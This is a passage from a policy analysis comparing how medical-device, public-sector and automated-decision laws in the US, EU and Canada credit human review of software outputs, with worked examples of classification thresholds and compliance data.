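A situation is critical if an accurate and timely diagnosis or treatment is vital to avoid death or long-term disability. Output that "treats or diagnoses" leads to immediate or near-term action. Output that "drives" management guides the next test or treatment, for example by sorting patients by urgency. Output that "informs" gives the clinician options or background but does not trigger immediate or near-term action.

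The matrix partly accounts for human decision-makers, because the category falls as the clinician takes over more of the decision. If laypeople use software in a serious situation without support from a specialist, the framework treats the situation as critical, which moves diagnostic software from category III to IV. In both cases, the category depends on the role that the manufacturer describes. If a doctor follows every suggestion from an "informing" program, the program does more than inform in practice, but its category doesn't change.

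### Rule 11 and the AI Act

The EU's Medical Device Regulation sorts devices into Classes I, IIa, IIb and III. Rule 11 puts software that informs diagnostic or treatment decisions in Class IIa by default. The class rises to IIb if those decisions could cause a serious deterioration in health or a surgical intervention, and to III if they could cause death or irreversible deterioration. Software that monitors the body is classified by separate criteria, and all other software is in Class I.

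The rule does not lower the class of software because a clinician reviews its output. It sets the class according to the decision and the worst harm that decision may cause. The EU's Medical Device Coordination Group, which issues guidance on the regulation, makes this less strict by mapping the international matrix onto the rule, which puts software that only drives the management of a critical condition in Class IIb instead of Class III. But even the lowest-risk cell of the matrix maps to Class IIa. Gleiss Lutz, a law firm, observes that the rule as written leaves virtually no medical software in Class I.

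From Class IIa upwards, a manufacturer needs a notified body, an independent organisation that checks the product before sale. Under Article 6(1) of the AI Act, the same requirement makes an AI device high-risk. The European Commission's draft guidelines on Article 6(1) explain that the Act relies on the classification in the product's own law rather than setting the product's risk profile itself. For medical software, Rule 11 therefore in effect also decides the AI Act tier.

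The 2026 amendments left this link in place. They narrowed the definition of a safety component because, according to a recital in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the old definition could have extended the high-risk tier further than was justified. The change helps the maker of an MRI scanner with an AI feature that only arranges menus, but it doesn't affect diagnostic software sold on its own, which is the product and not a component. Taylor Wessing's *Update AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* therefore considers it settled that the vast majority of AI medical devices are high-risk, because they need a notified body.

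The amendments may change how many duties come with the tier. The European Parliament and Council allowed the European Commission to limit specific AI Act duties where a product law already gives equal or better protection, provided that overall protection does not fall. The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify which duties. The Parliament had wanted to integrate the AI requirements fully into the product laws, according to the industry association MedTech Europe, but the Council's preference for parallel requirements prevailed.

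The industry has since turned to a revision of the device laws themselves, which the Commission proposed in December 2025. A Commission speaker quoted by RAPS, a professional society for regulatory staff, said the changes to Rule 11 should match software classes better to clinical risk and avoid needlessly high classes. RAPS's *EU Parliament's public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions* reports that the committee has largely kept the proposal. If a new Rule 11 put a program in Class I and it no longer needed a notified body, the program would also leave the AI Act's high-risk tier, even if Article 6 stayed the same.

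The proposal would also move the device laws to Section B of the AI Act's list of product laws. AI devices that need a third-party check would still be labelled high-risk, but most of the Act's high-risk duties would no longer apply to them directly.

### Counting safeguards outside the software

IEC 62304, an international standard for developing medical device software, comes closest to giving full credit for oversight. It has three software safety classes, and in the version amended in 2015 the manufacturer assigns them as follows:

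- Class A covers software that cannot contribute to a hazardous situation, or that can do so but poses no unacceptable risk once the manufacturer has counted risk controls outside the software.
- Class B covers software that still poses an unacceptable risk after those controls, where the possible harm is a non-serious injury.
- Class C covers software that still poses an unacceptable risk after those controls, where the possible harm is death or serious injury.

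The standard requires the manufacturer to assume that the software will fail, with a probability of 1. In the formula for residual harm, this sets the error rate to its maximum, so the class depends on the catch rate and the severity. External controls determine the catch rate. They can be hardware, a separate program or health care procedures, so a nurse who checks a calculated dose before giving it can count as a control.

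This is sensible, because nobody can reliably estimate how often a new program will fail. But the standard doesn't set a minimum share of failures that a human check must catch. Manufacturers are supposed to verify that their risk controls work, and it is much easier to verify a pressure valve than a human check that depends on staffing at hundreds of hospitals.

The benefit of a lower class is also modest. Class C requires a detailed design for every unit of the software, Class B requires an architecture and tests of the units, and Class A requires none of these. The class does not determine whether the product needs approval. Under its 2023 guidance, the FDA decides how much software documentation a manufacturer must submit by assessing the risk of death or serious injury before any risk controls are applied.

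### One scan tool under four schemes

The tool that looks for bleeding in head CT scans alerts the radiologist to a suspected bleed and moves that scan to the front of the queue. The radiologist eventually reads every scan.

| Scheme | Result for the tool | How the radiologist affects it |
|---|---|---|
| US device classes | Class II | The label assumes that a radiologist reads the scans |
| International matrix | Category III of IV | The tool sets priorities and leaves the diagnosis to the radiologist |
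| EU Rule 11 | Class IIb, or III on a strict reading | Only through the matrix, if at all |
| IEC 62304 | Anything from A to C | A reliable human check can lower the class |

In the United States, the tool fits the existing type for radiology triage software. A version marketed as giving a final diagnosis without a radiologist would probably count as a new type and start in Class III, and the matrix would put it in category IV. In the EU, the strict reading of Rule 11 is easy to defend because a delayed diagnosis of a brain bleed can kill. Whether the tool is in Class IIb or III affects how closely the notified body examines it, but the tool is high-risk under the AI Act either way.

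IEC 62304 allows the widest range of classes for the same tool. If a patient could die because the tool failed and left an urgent scan at the back of the queue, the software is in Class C. But if the manufacturer specifies that a radiologist must read every emergency scan within 20 minutes, whatever the tool's output, it could argue that a failure no longer creates an unacceptable risk and assign Class A. A hospital with one radiologist on duty at night might regularly miss that target while using a tool that was developed as Class A software.

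### Software that US law does not treat as a device

The largest credit for oversight in US device law lies outside the three classes. In the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, Congress removed some clinical decision support software from the definition of a device altogether. A program that qualifies needs no FDA clearance and faces none of the controls described above. It must meet four criteria, which the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), its current guidance, sets out:

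1. The software does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a diagnostic test, or a pattern or signal from a system such as a heart monitor.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's records or clinical guidelines.
3. It supports a health care professional, or gives one recommendations, about preventing, diagnosing or treating a condition.
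4. It enables that professional to review the basis of the recommendations independently, so that they do not rely primarily on the software when deciding about a patient.

The head-scan tool fails the first criterion, however well radiologists check it. This is odd for a scheme based on human review, because a radiologist can check an image tool by looking at the same image, which is often easier than checking a ranking of drugs against a database of clinical studies. The FDA's explanation is mostly that image tools have counted as devices for many years.

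The third criterion excludes software for patients, so software that gives the same advice to someone at home is a device. The fourth criterion, which matters most here, depends on what the software enables and what its maker intends, so a program can meet it even if no doctor ever reviews anything.

### How the FDA reads the exemption

In its 2022 guidance, the FDA interpreted the exemption narrowly. Software failed the third criterion if it gave one specific recommendation or supported a time-critical decision. The FDA cited automation bias, reasoning that people are more likely to over-rely on software when it offers a single answer or when they have to hurry.

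Industry objected strongly to the FDA's 2022 guidance on clinical decision support software. McCarty (2026), in *FDA reissues controversial CDS final guidance*, wrote that it had set a dismal record for pushback. The Clinical Decision Support Coalition, a group that includes software developers, petitioned the FDA in 2023 to withdraw the guidance, arguing that its limits on single recommendations and urgent decisions were not in the statute. The objection has some merit, because Congress made the exemption depend on whether a professional can review the basis of a recommendation, and a single recommendation can be as easy to review as several.

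The FDA issued new guidance on 6 January 2026 and a corrected version on 29 January. Software that gives a single recommendation still technically fails the third criterion, but the FDA now says it does not intend to enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software otherwise qualifies. Its examples include software that recommends a specific antibiotic from a patient's symptoms and history, and software that predicts future heart problems from blood pressure, weight, smoking and a blood test. The policy does not cover software that predicts a heart problem in the next 24 hours.

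The condition about a single appropriate option is hard to apply because doctors often disagree, for example about which antibiotic is best. If the software shows only one, its user may not learn that there were others. In practice, the developer decides first whether other options are worth mentioning.

The FDA also moved its main discussion of urgency and automation to the fourth criterion. It now reasons that a professional making a critical, time-sensitive decision is unlikely to have time to review the basis of a recommendation. An article in the National Law Review warns developers that "time-critical" could still cover many health care settings. Law firms disagree about how much has changed overall. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) calls the updates incremental, while McDermott Will & Schulte's *FDA loosens the reins* (2026) describes a more hands-off approach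 that lets more products reach the market without FDA review.

For software that is not time-critical, the fourth criterion depends largely on disclosure. The FDA recommends that developers identify the intended users and patients, list the inputs, and describe in plain language how they built and validated the algorithm. The output should also show the relevant facts about the individual patient and identify any missing data.

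Two of the FDA's examples show that a program's classification can depend on what information it gives the doctor. One program ranks cancer drugs by the results of clinical studies. It qualifies for the exemption because it gives the doctor the full study reports, identifies the studies that best match the patient and explains the ranking. Another ranks depression treatments in much the same way, but it is a device because it withholds the full reports and doesn't identify the best-matching studies. In both cases the FDA expects the doctor to have enough time and training to assess the studies, but it doesn't require the developer to show that doctors open them.

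The EU would treat the two programs alike. Both provide information for treatment decisions, so Rule 11 would put them in at least Class IIa, and if they use AI, they would be high-risk under the AI Act. The same cancer program, used by the same doctor, could therefore be outside device regulation in the United States and in the AI Act's strictest tier short of a ban in the EU.

### Whether being able to check predicts checking

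The FDA holds that professionals with enough time and a clear explanation of the basis for a recommendation can use their own judgement without relying primarily on the software. These are plausible minimum conditions. A doctor who can't see that a program ignored a patient's kidney disease is unlikely to notice the mistake unless the recommendation looks wrong for some other reason.

But the catch rate depends on how many of the wrong recommendations doctors check and how often those checks find and correct the error. Disclosure mainly improves the success rate of the checks. Suppose it doubles that rate from 40% to 80%, but doctors check only a quarter of the wrong recommendations. The catch rate rises from 10% to 20%. If doctors checked three quarters of the wrong recommendations from a more opaque program, with checks succeeding 40% of the time, they would catch 30%. These figures are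 invented, but they show that a program that is easier to check can have a lower catch rate.

Disclosure could even discourage checking if a busy doctor sees a page of validation results and assumes that someone else has already done it. Experiments on automation bias suggest that clinicians may accept wrong advice even when they could have spotted the error. The FDA accepts part of this argument, since it assumes that hurried professionals will not review advice properly, but it does not extend that assumption to a family doctor who has no emergency but sees 30 patients a day.

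Modern AI makes the criterion harder to meet in substance. When a program applies a published guideline, a doctor can read the guideline to see the basis for a recommendation. A description of a neural network's training data and average accuracy does little to explain why it recommended this drug for this patient. In its guidance, which applies to software of any complexity, the FDA asks for a summary of the general approach and information about how the program applied its logic to the patient. One example in the guidance, a program trained on 100,000 cases that suggests follow-up after mammograms, counts as a device partly because doctors can't see which variables influenced its suggestions. A developer could add a generated explanation, but it might not match what the network did, and a doctor would have difficulty checking.

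The FDA already applies a better test to image-marking software. It requires evidence that the software improves radiologists' performance, even though a radiologist looks at every image. For exempt software that ranks cancer drugs, the FDA says only that developers may in some cases need to test usability. Srivastava's proposed test with planted errors would directly measure the share of errors that users catch, but many exempt programs, such as vaccination reminders, probably don't justify the cost.

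Congress allows the FDA to issue an order that makes exempt software a device again if the agency finds that the software is reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences. The FDA must consider how likely and how severe the harm would be if the software failed, who uses it and where, and whether professionals have a reasonable opportunity to review the basis for its output. These factors are close to those that determine residual risk, although the last one covers whether professionals can check the output, not how often they do.

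## Canada's impact assessment: a score that can be lowered by safeguards

Canada's federal government awards points for safeguards, and enough points can move an automated system to a lower impact level. A department must complete a questionnaire called the Algorithmic Impact Assessment before it uses an automated system to make or support an administrative decision, such as granting a work permit. The answers place the system at one of four impact levels, and the level determines many of the department's duties under the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, which took effect in April 2019.

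The directive covers about 97 federal institutions, according to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, and it applies even when an officer makes the final decision. It covers a tool that summarises a client's file for an officer, but not one that only checks whether all mandatory fields on a form are filled in. It can apply to software that follows rules written by staff, as well as to AI.

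A Canadian department answers questions about its own staff and procedures, so it can find out how many errors its reviewers catch much more easily than a provider under the AI Act can.

### How the score works

The questionnaire has 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation, according to *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, a page that the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat updated in May 2026. The risk questions give a raw impact score of up to 169 points. Questions about data account for 55 of these points and questions about the effects of the decision for 52. The remaining points come from questions about the project (22), the system (17), the algorithm (15) and the type of decision (8).

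The mitigation questions produce a separate score of at most 77 points. Consultation is worth up to 10, and measures for data quality, procedural fairness and privacy are worth up to 67. The two scores combine into a current score as follows:

- If the mitigation score is below 80% of its maximum, the current score equals the raw impact score.
- If the mitigation score is 80% of its maximum or more, the current score is the raw impact score minus 15%.

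Since 80% of 77 is 61.6, a department needs 62 mitigation points to get the score reduction. The level depends on the current score as a percentage of the highest possible raw score. The requirements in this table come from the 2023 text of the directive, which the government revised in 2025.

| Level | Score | Human involvement | Expert review | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I (little or no impact) | 0–25% | None required | None | None |
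| II (moderate) | 26–50% | None required | At least one expert, or a journal article | None |
| III (high) | 51–75% | Set points for human intervention, and a person makes the final decision | At least one expert, or a journal article | Head of the department's civil service |
| IV (very high) | 76–100% | Same as Level III | At least two experts, or a journal article | Treasury Board, a cabinet committee |

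The score adds up points for risky features. It does not estimate expected harm or include the share of errors that human oversight catches. It also takes little account of scale. The 2025 questionnaire asks what proportion of a programme's clients the system will cover, but not the number of clients, so a tool used on all 500 clients of a small programme gets a higher answer than one used on 100,000 of a large programme's million clients.

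### When the discount changes the level

Suppose a department builds a tool that recommends whether to grant a disability benefit, and the tool has a raw impact score of 90 and 61 mitigation points. This puts it in Level III, so an officer must make the final decision. If the department earns one more mitigation point, perhaps by publishing its procedure for testing data, the tool drops to Level II, where the directive does not require a person to make the decision.

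| Raw impact score | Mitigation score | Current score | Share of 169 | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 61 | 90 | 53% | III |
| 90 | 62 | 76.5 | 45% | II |
| 110 | 61 | 110 | 65% | III |
| 110 | 62 | 93.5 | 55% | III |

If the raw score were 110, the same extra point would leave the tool in Level III. The discount can lower a system by one level at most, and only when the raw score is not far above a boundary. A system can move from Level II to Level I if its raw score is at most about 29% of the maximum, from III to II if it is at most about 59%, and from IV to III if it is at most about 88%.

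It is odd that an extra point for paperwork about data removes the requirement for an officer to decide, since the point doesn't make the tool's recommendations any more accurate. The department still couldn't simply remove the officers, because it has to update its assessment when the system's functionality changes, and a switch to full automation might raise the raw score.

The discount is capped at 15%, which limits the damage from exaggerated claims about safeguards. Industrial safety engineers also cap the credit they give for a human response. But Canada's discount is all or nothing. A department with 61 mitigation points gets no discount, while departments with 62 and 77 points get the same one.

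### Two published assessments

Employment and Social Development Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* covers a machine learning tool for employment insurance. When new information arrives about a claim, officers may have to recalculate the benefit. This has created about 300,000 work items a year since 2013, and more than 1.7 million during the pandemic. The tool predicts whether a recalculation would raise the benefit, lower it or leave it unchanged, so that the programme can close the "no change" cases and officers can focus on the rest. The assessment gives the tool a raw impact score of 30 and a mitigation score of 29, which puts it in Level I.

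The other assessment covers two tools for work permit applications from people already in Canada. They sort applications by complexity and can find a routine applicant eligible, but they cannot refuse anyone or recommend a refusal. An officer checks whether the applicant is admissible and makes the final decision on every application. *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results*, from Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada (IRCC), reports a raw impact score of 52 and a mitigation score of 35 for the tools, which are in Level II.

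Both departments used an older version of the questionnaire. An earlier edition of the *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* page lists that version's maximum scores as 126 for risk and 46 for mitigation, with the same discount rule, so a department needed 37 mitigation points to qualify for the discount. The insurance tool was eight points short and the immigration tools were two short. The discount would not have changed either impact level, because the insurance tool was already in the lowest level and the immigration tools would have gone from 41% to 35%, which is still Level II.

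Several of the questions concern how the work is divided between the system and the people who use it.

| Answer | Counts towards | Insurance tool | Immigration tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| The system partly automates the decision | Risk | 2 | 2 |
| The system makes assessments that need judgement | Risk | 0 (no) | 4 |
| Staff can override the system | Mitigation | 2 | 2 |
| The department logs overrides | Mitigation | 1 | 1 |
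| The audit trail shows who is authorised to decide | Mitigation | 0 (no) | 1 |

The two departments received the same points for partial automation, overrides and override logs, although their staff do very different work. An immigration officer decides every application. In the insurance programme, officers apparently never look at most of the claims the tool marks as "no change". Agents review a random sample, and an officer recalculates a claim if the client asks about it.

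If agents check claims at random, the share of errors they catch can't be higher than the share of claims they check, apart from errors found through client complaints. Employment and Social Development Canada does not say what share agents check. It reports that the model identifies "no change" claims with 90% accuracy. If this means that one closure in ten is wrong, closing 100,000 claims would produce 10,000 errors, and agents who checked 5% of the closures would find about 500 of them at best. In the department's worst case, the tool marks a claim as "no change" when the person is entitled to a higher benefit. That person may never know to ask about the decision.

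IRCC took more care over how officers use the tools. It trains them not to let the sorting influence their decisions, and explains in its manual that the categories don't indicate how risky a client is. The department describes these as measures against automation bias, but the questionnaire it used gave no points for them. IRCC also monitors whether officers reach the same positive eligibility findings as the tools. Agreement would be good evidence only if the officers decided without seeing the tools' results, because automation bias would also make them agree.

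Under the scoring used for both assessments, a department could have earned the discount without any way to override the system. A department that answered "no" to both override questions lost three points but could still earn 43, and the discount required only 37.

### Departments score themselves

The department that wants to use a system completes the questionnaire itself. It does so at the start of the design phase, when many of the mitigation questions are about its plans, and again before the system goes into use. *Assessing AI Impact Assessments*, a classroom study from 2023, notes that the Canadian questionnaire updates the score in real time as people answer. This lets an official who doesn't like the score see which answers would change it.

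The version both departments used keeps the answers on the user's own computer, and the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment* page invites people to use the questionnaire as many times as they need. There is no sign that either department abused this.

The rule for unknown answers is harder to defend. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat tells departments that don't know an answer to choose the option with the lowest score. This is cautious for mitigation questions, because a department gets no credit for a safeguard it can't confirm, but on risk questions it means a department can end up in a lower level by knowing less about its system. US device law, by contrast, can put a device in a higher class when evidence is missing.

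Outside experts check some of the answers. The first step for reviewers in the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* (2025) is to compare the answers with the available information and confirm the impact level. But only systems at Level II or above need a peer review, so a department that wrongly scores its system as Level I avoids the review that would probably find the mistake.

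In the insurance assessment, the department said its tool connects to other IT systems, which added four risk points. It also said it uses the information in a closed system with no connections to other systems, which earned a mitigation point. These answers are unlikely to both be right. The contradiction didn't change the impact level. A reviewer might have noticed it, but nobody outside the department was required to look for it.

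One strength of the scheme is that departments have to publish their results, so anyone can find such problems. *How Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment Process and Algorithm Has Evolved*, Kaye's review for the World Privacy Forum, counted 22 published assessments by August 2024, nearly half of them from the immigration department. These were the main public source of information for the immigration lawyer William Tao about systems that affect clients' cases. The count was some progress, since an early article, Research Money's *New algorithmic assessment tool promotes responsible use of AI in government*, had cited a newspaper report that only one assessment existed, submitted by the Treasury Board itself.

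Kaye also warns that a numerical score can create risks if people misinterpret it. Benoit Deshaies, an official who helps oversee the questionnaire, told the World Privacy Forum that the assessments had improved but were still uneven. IT departments had often handled the early ones without involving colleagues who understood the law or the effects on people's rights.

### The 2025 revision

The government reviews the directive every two years. It held a consultation on the 2025 revision from 19 November 2024 to 8 January 2025, with increasing and verifying departments' compliance among the goals. *AIGS weighs in on the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a submission from the advocacy group AIGS Canada, took nuclear power and aviation as models and called for continuous monitoring, stronger human oversight and mandatory safety cases (structured, evidence-backed arguments that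 a system is safe). Departments had until 24 June 2026 to bring existing systems into compliance, according to *SCITUS* (2026), a proposed framework for managing AI risk in Canada.

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2025) removes the question about whether staff can override the system but keeps the one about logging overrides. Removing the first is sensible, since the power to override may exist only on paper, as in Poland's employment offices. New mitigation questions cover whether the department has processes to keep decision-makers impartial when they use the system, trains them about automation bias, and monitors the system's performance over time. The immigration department's training would now count in its favour, but a department can answer "yes" after holding a course even if its officers catch no more errors than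 before.

*Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), a consultation draft from the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat, also proposed stronger duties. At Levels III and IV, people would have to review the system's decisions or recommendations for accuracy and appropriateness. At Levels I and II, the system could still decide alone, but people would take part in quality assurance and could override its decisions. At every level, departments would have to record overrides, complaints and unexpected impacts, and use them to correct problems.

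Override records are useful, but they don't show what share of a system's errors officers catch. If officers overrode a system 50 times in a year, they may have caught 50 of its 55 errors or 50 of 500, and some of the overrides may have been mistakes. To estimate the share, the department would have to find the errors its officers missed. It could give a random sample of cases to other officers who can't see the system's output, or plant known errors as Srivastava suggests. A department that employs both the officers and the people who run the system could do either before launch, but the revised questionnaire has no question about the share of errors that staff catch.

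## Laws that apply only when a human does not really decide

Canada's questionnaire limits the discount for safeguards to 15% of the risk score. Some other laws set no such limit, and their main duties apply only if no person really makes the decision. A bank or an employer can avoid those duties by having somebody decide, so the effect of these laws depends on how much of the decision that person must make.

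### When a credit score is the decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, covers decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal effects on a person or affect them in a similarly significant way. An organisation may make such a decision only if a contract with the person requires it, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. If it relies on a contract or consent, it must also let the person contest the decision and obtain human intervention.

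Read literally, "solely" lets a bank avoid the rule by having an employee press the last button. The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) made this harder in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), which lawyers usually call SCHUFA after the German credit agency involved. According to Thomas Helbing's *CJEU, judgment of 7 December 2023, C-634/21, SCHUFA Holding (Scoring)*, a lender refused the applicant credit based on a SCHUFA score, and the applicant asked for the logic behind the score and the erasure of the data. An administrative court in Wiesbaden heard the dispute and asked the CJEU whether calculating a score could count as an automated decision.

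Verfassungsblog (2023) divides Article 22 into three conditions: there must be a decision about an individual, it must rest solely on automated processing, and it must have legal or similarly significant effects. SCHUFA clearly calculated its scores automatically, and refusing credit is the kind of decision Article 22 covers. The difficult question was whether a score counts as a decision, since the bank turned the applicant down.

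The CJEU relied on the Wiesbaden court's account of how lenders behave. Lenders drew "strongly" on the scores, and a low score led to refusal "in almost all cases", even if humans took part, according to Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors*. The CJEU therefore held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision when a lender draws strongly on it to enter into, carry out or end a contract.

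The CJEU also wanted to close a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as the decision, the bank could say its employee had decided, and SCHUFA could say the bank had. The applicant would have no rights under Article 22 against SCHUFA, and the bank might be unable to explain a score it did not calculate. Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* adds that the CJEU read Article 22(1) as a prohibition in principle, so it applies even if nobody invokes it. Michalsons notes that the CJEU left the Wiesbaden court to decide whether a German exemption allows this kind of scoring.

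Under this ruling, SCHUFA's legal position depends on what its customers do. If one bank refuses every applicant with a low score and another makes its own assessment of each applicant's income and savings, the same score can be a decision at the first bank and only evidence at the second. This approach reflects real practice more closely than a list of uses does, but a credit agency may not know how carefully its customers' loan officers work.

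How often lenders follow a score is also a poor guide to how well they check it. Suppose 1,000 people get low scores and 30 of them are creditworthy. A loan officer who catches all 30 mistakes still follows the score 97% of the time, compared with 100% for one who never opens a file.

### New York City's test for hiring tools

New York City's Local Law 144 covers automated tools that "substantially assist or replace" an employer's judgement in hiring and promotion. The city council passed it in 2021, and it became enforceable in July 2023. According to *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026* (2026), the law requires an independent bias audit from the past year, a public summary of the results, and a notice to candidates at least ten business days before the tool assesses them.

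The city's implementing rules narrowed the phrase "substantially assist," which could otherwise describe almost any score that a recruiter reads. The law now covers a tool only if its output is the sole criterion, outweighs every other criterion or overrides a human decision. FairNow's *What Is the NYC AI Hiring Law?* paraphrases this test for employers.

Suppose an employer gives an AI score a weight of 40%, an interview 40% and a work sample 20%. The score doesn't outweigh the interview, so the employer needs no audit. If the employer moves one percentage point from the interview to the score, it needs an audit, even though the tool is just as accurate and the recruiters are just as careful. The employer sets these weights itself and doesn't have to tell the city about a tool it considers out of scope.

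### What the New York data show

The main study of compliance is *Null Compliance* (2024), by researchers at Cornell University, the Data & Society Research Institute and Consumer Reports. Its 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found 18 with published audit reports and 13 with notices to applicants.

According to the study, a missing report doesn't prove a violation, because employers have substantial discretion over whether their tools are in scope. An employer may publish nothing because it has no such tool, its recruiters give the tool less weight than something else, it has never heard of the law, or it is ignoring it. The share of covered employers that published the required audit could be anywhere from about 5%, if all 391 used tools covered by the law, to 100%, if only the 18 that published one did. The study can't determine the actual share, but it does show that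 applicants who look for an audit will rarely find one.

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published a later audit of the city department that enforces the law. It covered July 2023 to June 2025, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. The Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective", and DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) lists poor handling of complaints and inaccurate compliance reviews among the reasons. The department had found one problem among 32 companies. State auditors found at least 17 instances of potential non-compliance in the same group, according to AI Audits USA's *Local Law 144 Statistics*.

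This makes the city's low count of violations weak evidence that employers comply. But the 17 instances are only potential violations, the 32 companies are a small group that may not be typical, and the figures don't distinguish deliberate evasion from ignorance.

The Comptroller said in a statement reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025) that the department had particular trouble when employers did not disclose their use of AI or post audits. The law makes this problem almost unavoidable, because an employer that has decided its tool is out of scope looks the same from outside as one that is breaking the law. The city has promised improvements.

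### California and Colorado

Stricter tests take effect in two states on 1 January 2027. California's regulations, which Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, compares with Colorado's law, apply when a business uses technology to "substantially replace" human decision-making in areas such as lending, housing and employment. This means using the output to make a significant decision without human involvement. To count as human involvement, a reviewer must meet three conditions:

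- They know how to interpret and use the output.
- They review and analyse the output and any other relevant information.
- They have the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis.

If the reviewer fails any of these, the business has to notify people beforehand and let them either opt out or appeal to someone who can overturn the decision. Exceptions include some hiring and admissions tools that work as intended without unlawful discrimination.

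The recruiter who glances at a score and clicks "confirm" would fail this test, and the undertrained advisers in Poland's employment offices probably would too. The test is also stricter than the US exemption for clinical software, which depends on whether a professional can review the basis for a recommendation. But it doesn't set a minimum share of the tool's mistakes that the reviewer must catch, so a trained recruiter who reads every file and still misses 80% of them counts as human involvement.

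Colorado's trigger is much easier to meet. Under the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), the duties apply if an output is more than a minor factor in a consequential decision and affects its outcome, for example by ranking or recommending people. Even when a person makes the final decision, the law covers the tool if its output influenced that person. In *Comments on Colorado ADMT Rulemaking* (2026), CCIA, a technology industry association, complained that this threshold was significantly lower than California's and asked the state to tighten it.

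The August draft of the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026) illustrates what an employer must tell a rejected candidate with a case in which the employer gives an automated score the same weight as its interviewers' scores. New York City's law would not cover the same tool, because its score doesn't outweigh the others. California's rules probably wouldn't cover it either, if the people making the decision met the three conditions.

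In California, the duties do not apply when a qualified reviewer takes part in the decision. Colorado instead makes human review one of the duties. A person who gets an adverse decision can ask for "meaningful human review", which the company must provide as far as is commercially reasonable. The reviewer must have training and the authority to override the decision, must consider the primary evidence, and must not default to the system's output.

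### Colorado's presumption

Proving that a score influenced a recruiter is difficult, so Colorado's attorney general has made employers prove that it did not. An October draft presumed that a tool's output had influenced a decision if the decision-maker had reviewed the output and the decision was consistent with it. Crenshaw (2026) argued in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, a submission for the US Chamber of Commerce, that this confuses correlation with causation. Crenshaw wrote that the rule "penalizes accuracy", because a trained reviewer who independently reaches the same conclusion as the tool would trigger the presumption, and warned that it would remove the incentive to have humans review decisions at all.

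The first objection has merit, because the perfect loan officer in the earlier example would also agree with the score 97% of the time. The second is overstated. Crenshaw acknowledges that the draft let employers rebut the presumption by showing that somebody had independently reviewed substantial information. Employers therefore still had a reason to do a proper review and record it.

The attorney general adopted the final rules on 19 November 2026. According to *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (Staney, 2026), the rules presume that a tool influenced a decision if it produces a rank, score, classification or recommendation about a person and the employer reviews that output before or during the decision. To rebut this presumption, the employer needs evidence about the decision-maker's time, their power to overrule the tool and the other information they considered. These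 requirements are close to the conditions for realistic oversight, but an employer can meet them without knowing how many errors its recruiters catch.

### The US federal memo

The US government's rules for its own use of AI fall between these laws and the EU AI Act. In memo M-25-21, issued in 2025, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) defines AI as "high-impact" when its output is a principal basis for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. OMB says AI can be high-impact "whether there is or is not human oversight".

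In a footnote, OMB explains that AI used in a high-impact area can fall outside the definition of high-impact AI if its output isn't actually a principal basis for the decision. A benefits office therefore can't avoid the label just by having an official check the tool's recommendations, but it might if officials decided mainly on other evidence. The European Commission's draft guidelines also disregard human involvement, but they classify a system by its intended purpose, whereas OMB classifies it by the part its output plays in the decision.

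OMB presumes that certain uses of AI are high-impact, including hiring federal staff, deciding on benefits and identifying criminal suspects. An official who thinks a listed use doesn't meet the definition has to explain why in writing to the agency's chief AI officer, and the agency has to publish a summary where the law allows. In New York City, an employer can decide that its hiring tool doesn't meet the definition in the city's law without telling anyone.

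| Rules | Main trigger | What a human can change |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22 | A decision rests solely on automated processing, which can include a score that others draw strongly on | Real consideration of other evidence takes the decision outside |
| New York City | The output is the only or weightiest criterion, or overrides a human decision | Giving another criterion equal weight takes the tool outside |
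| California | The business decides without human involvement | A reviewer who meets all three conditions takes the tool outside |
| Colorado | The output is more than a minor factor and affects the outcome | Evidence of independent review can rebut the presumption |
| M-25-21 | The output is a principal basis for a significant decision | Oversight alone changes nothing |

### Whether firms will add nominal reviewers

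The main argument against letting human involvement switch off a law has four premises:

1. The law lifts its duties if a human reviewer takes part in the decision.
2. A nominal reviewer, who approves whatever the system proposes, costs less than the duties.
3. The regulator can't distinguish nominal reviewers from real ones, or doesn't try.
4. Firms choose the cheapest arrangement that the regulator will accept.

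If all four are true, firms will add nominal reviewers, people will lose the law's protection, and the catch rate will stay close to zero.

The first premise is true of California's rules and of Article 22 read literally. It needs a small change to fit New York City's law, because an employer there can adjust the weights instead of adding a person. It is mostly false for M-25-21, and in Colorado it is true only of employers that can rebut the presumption.

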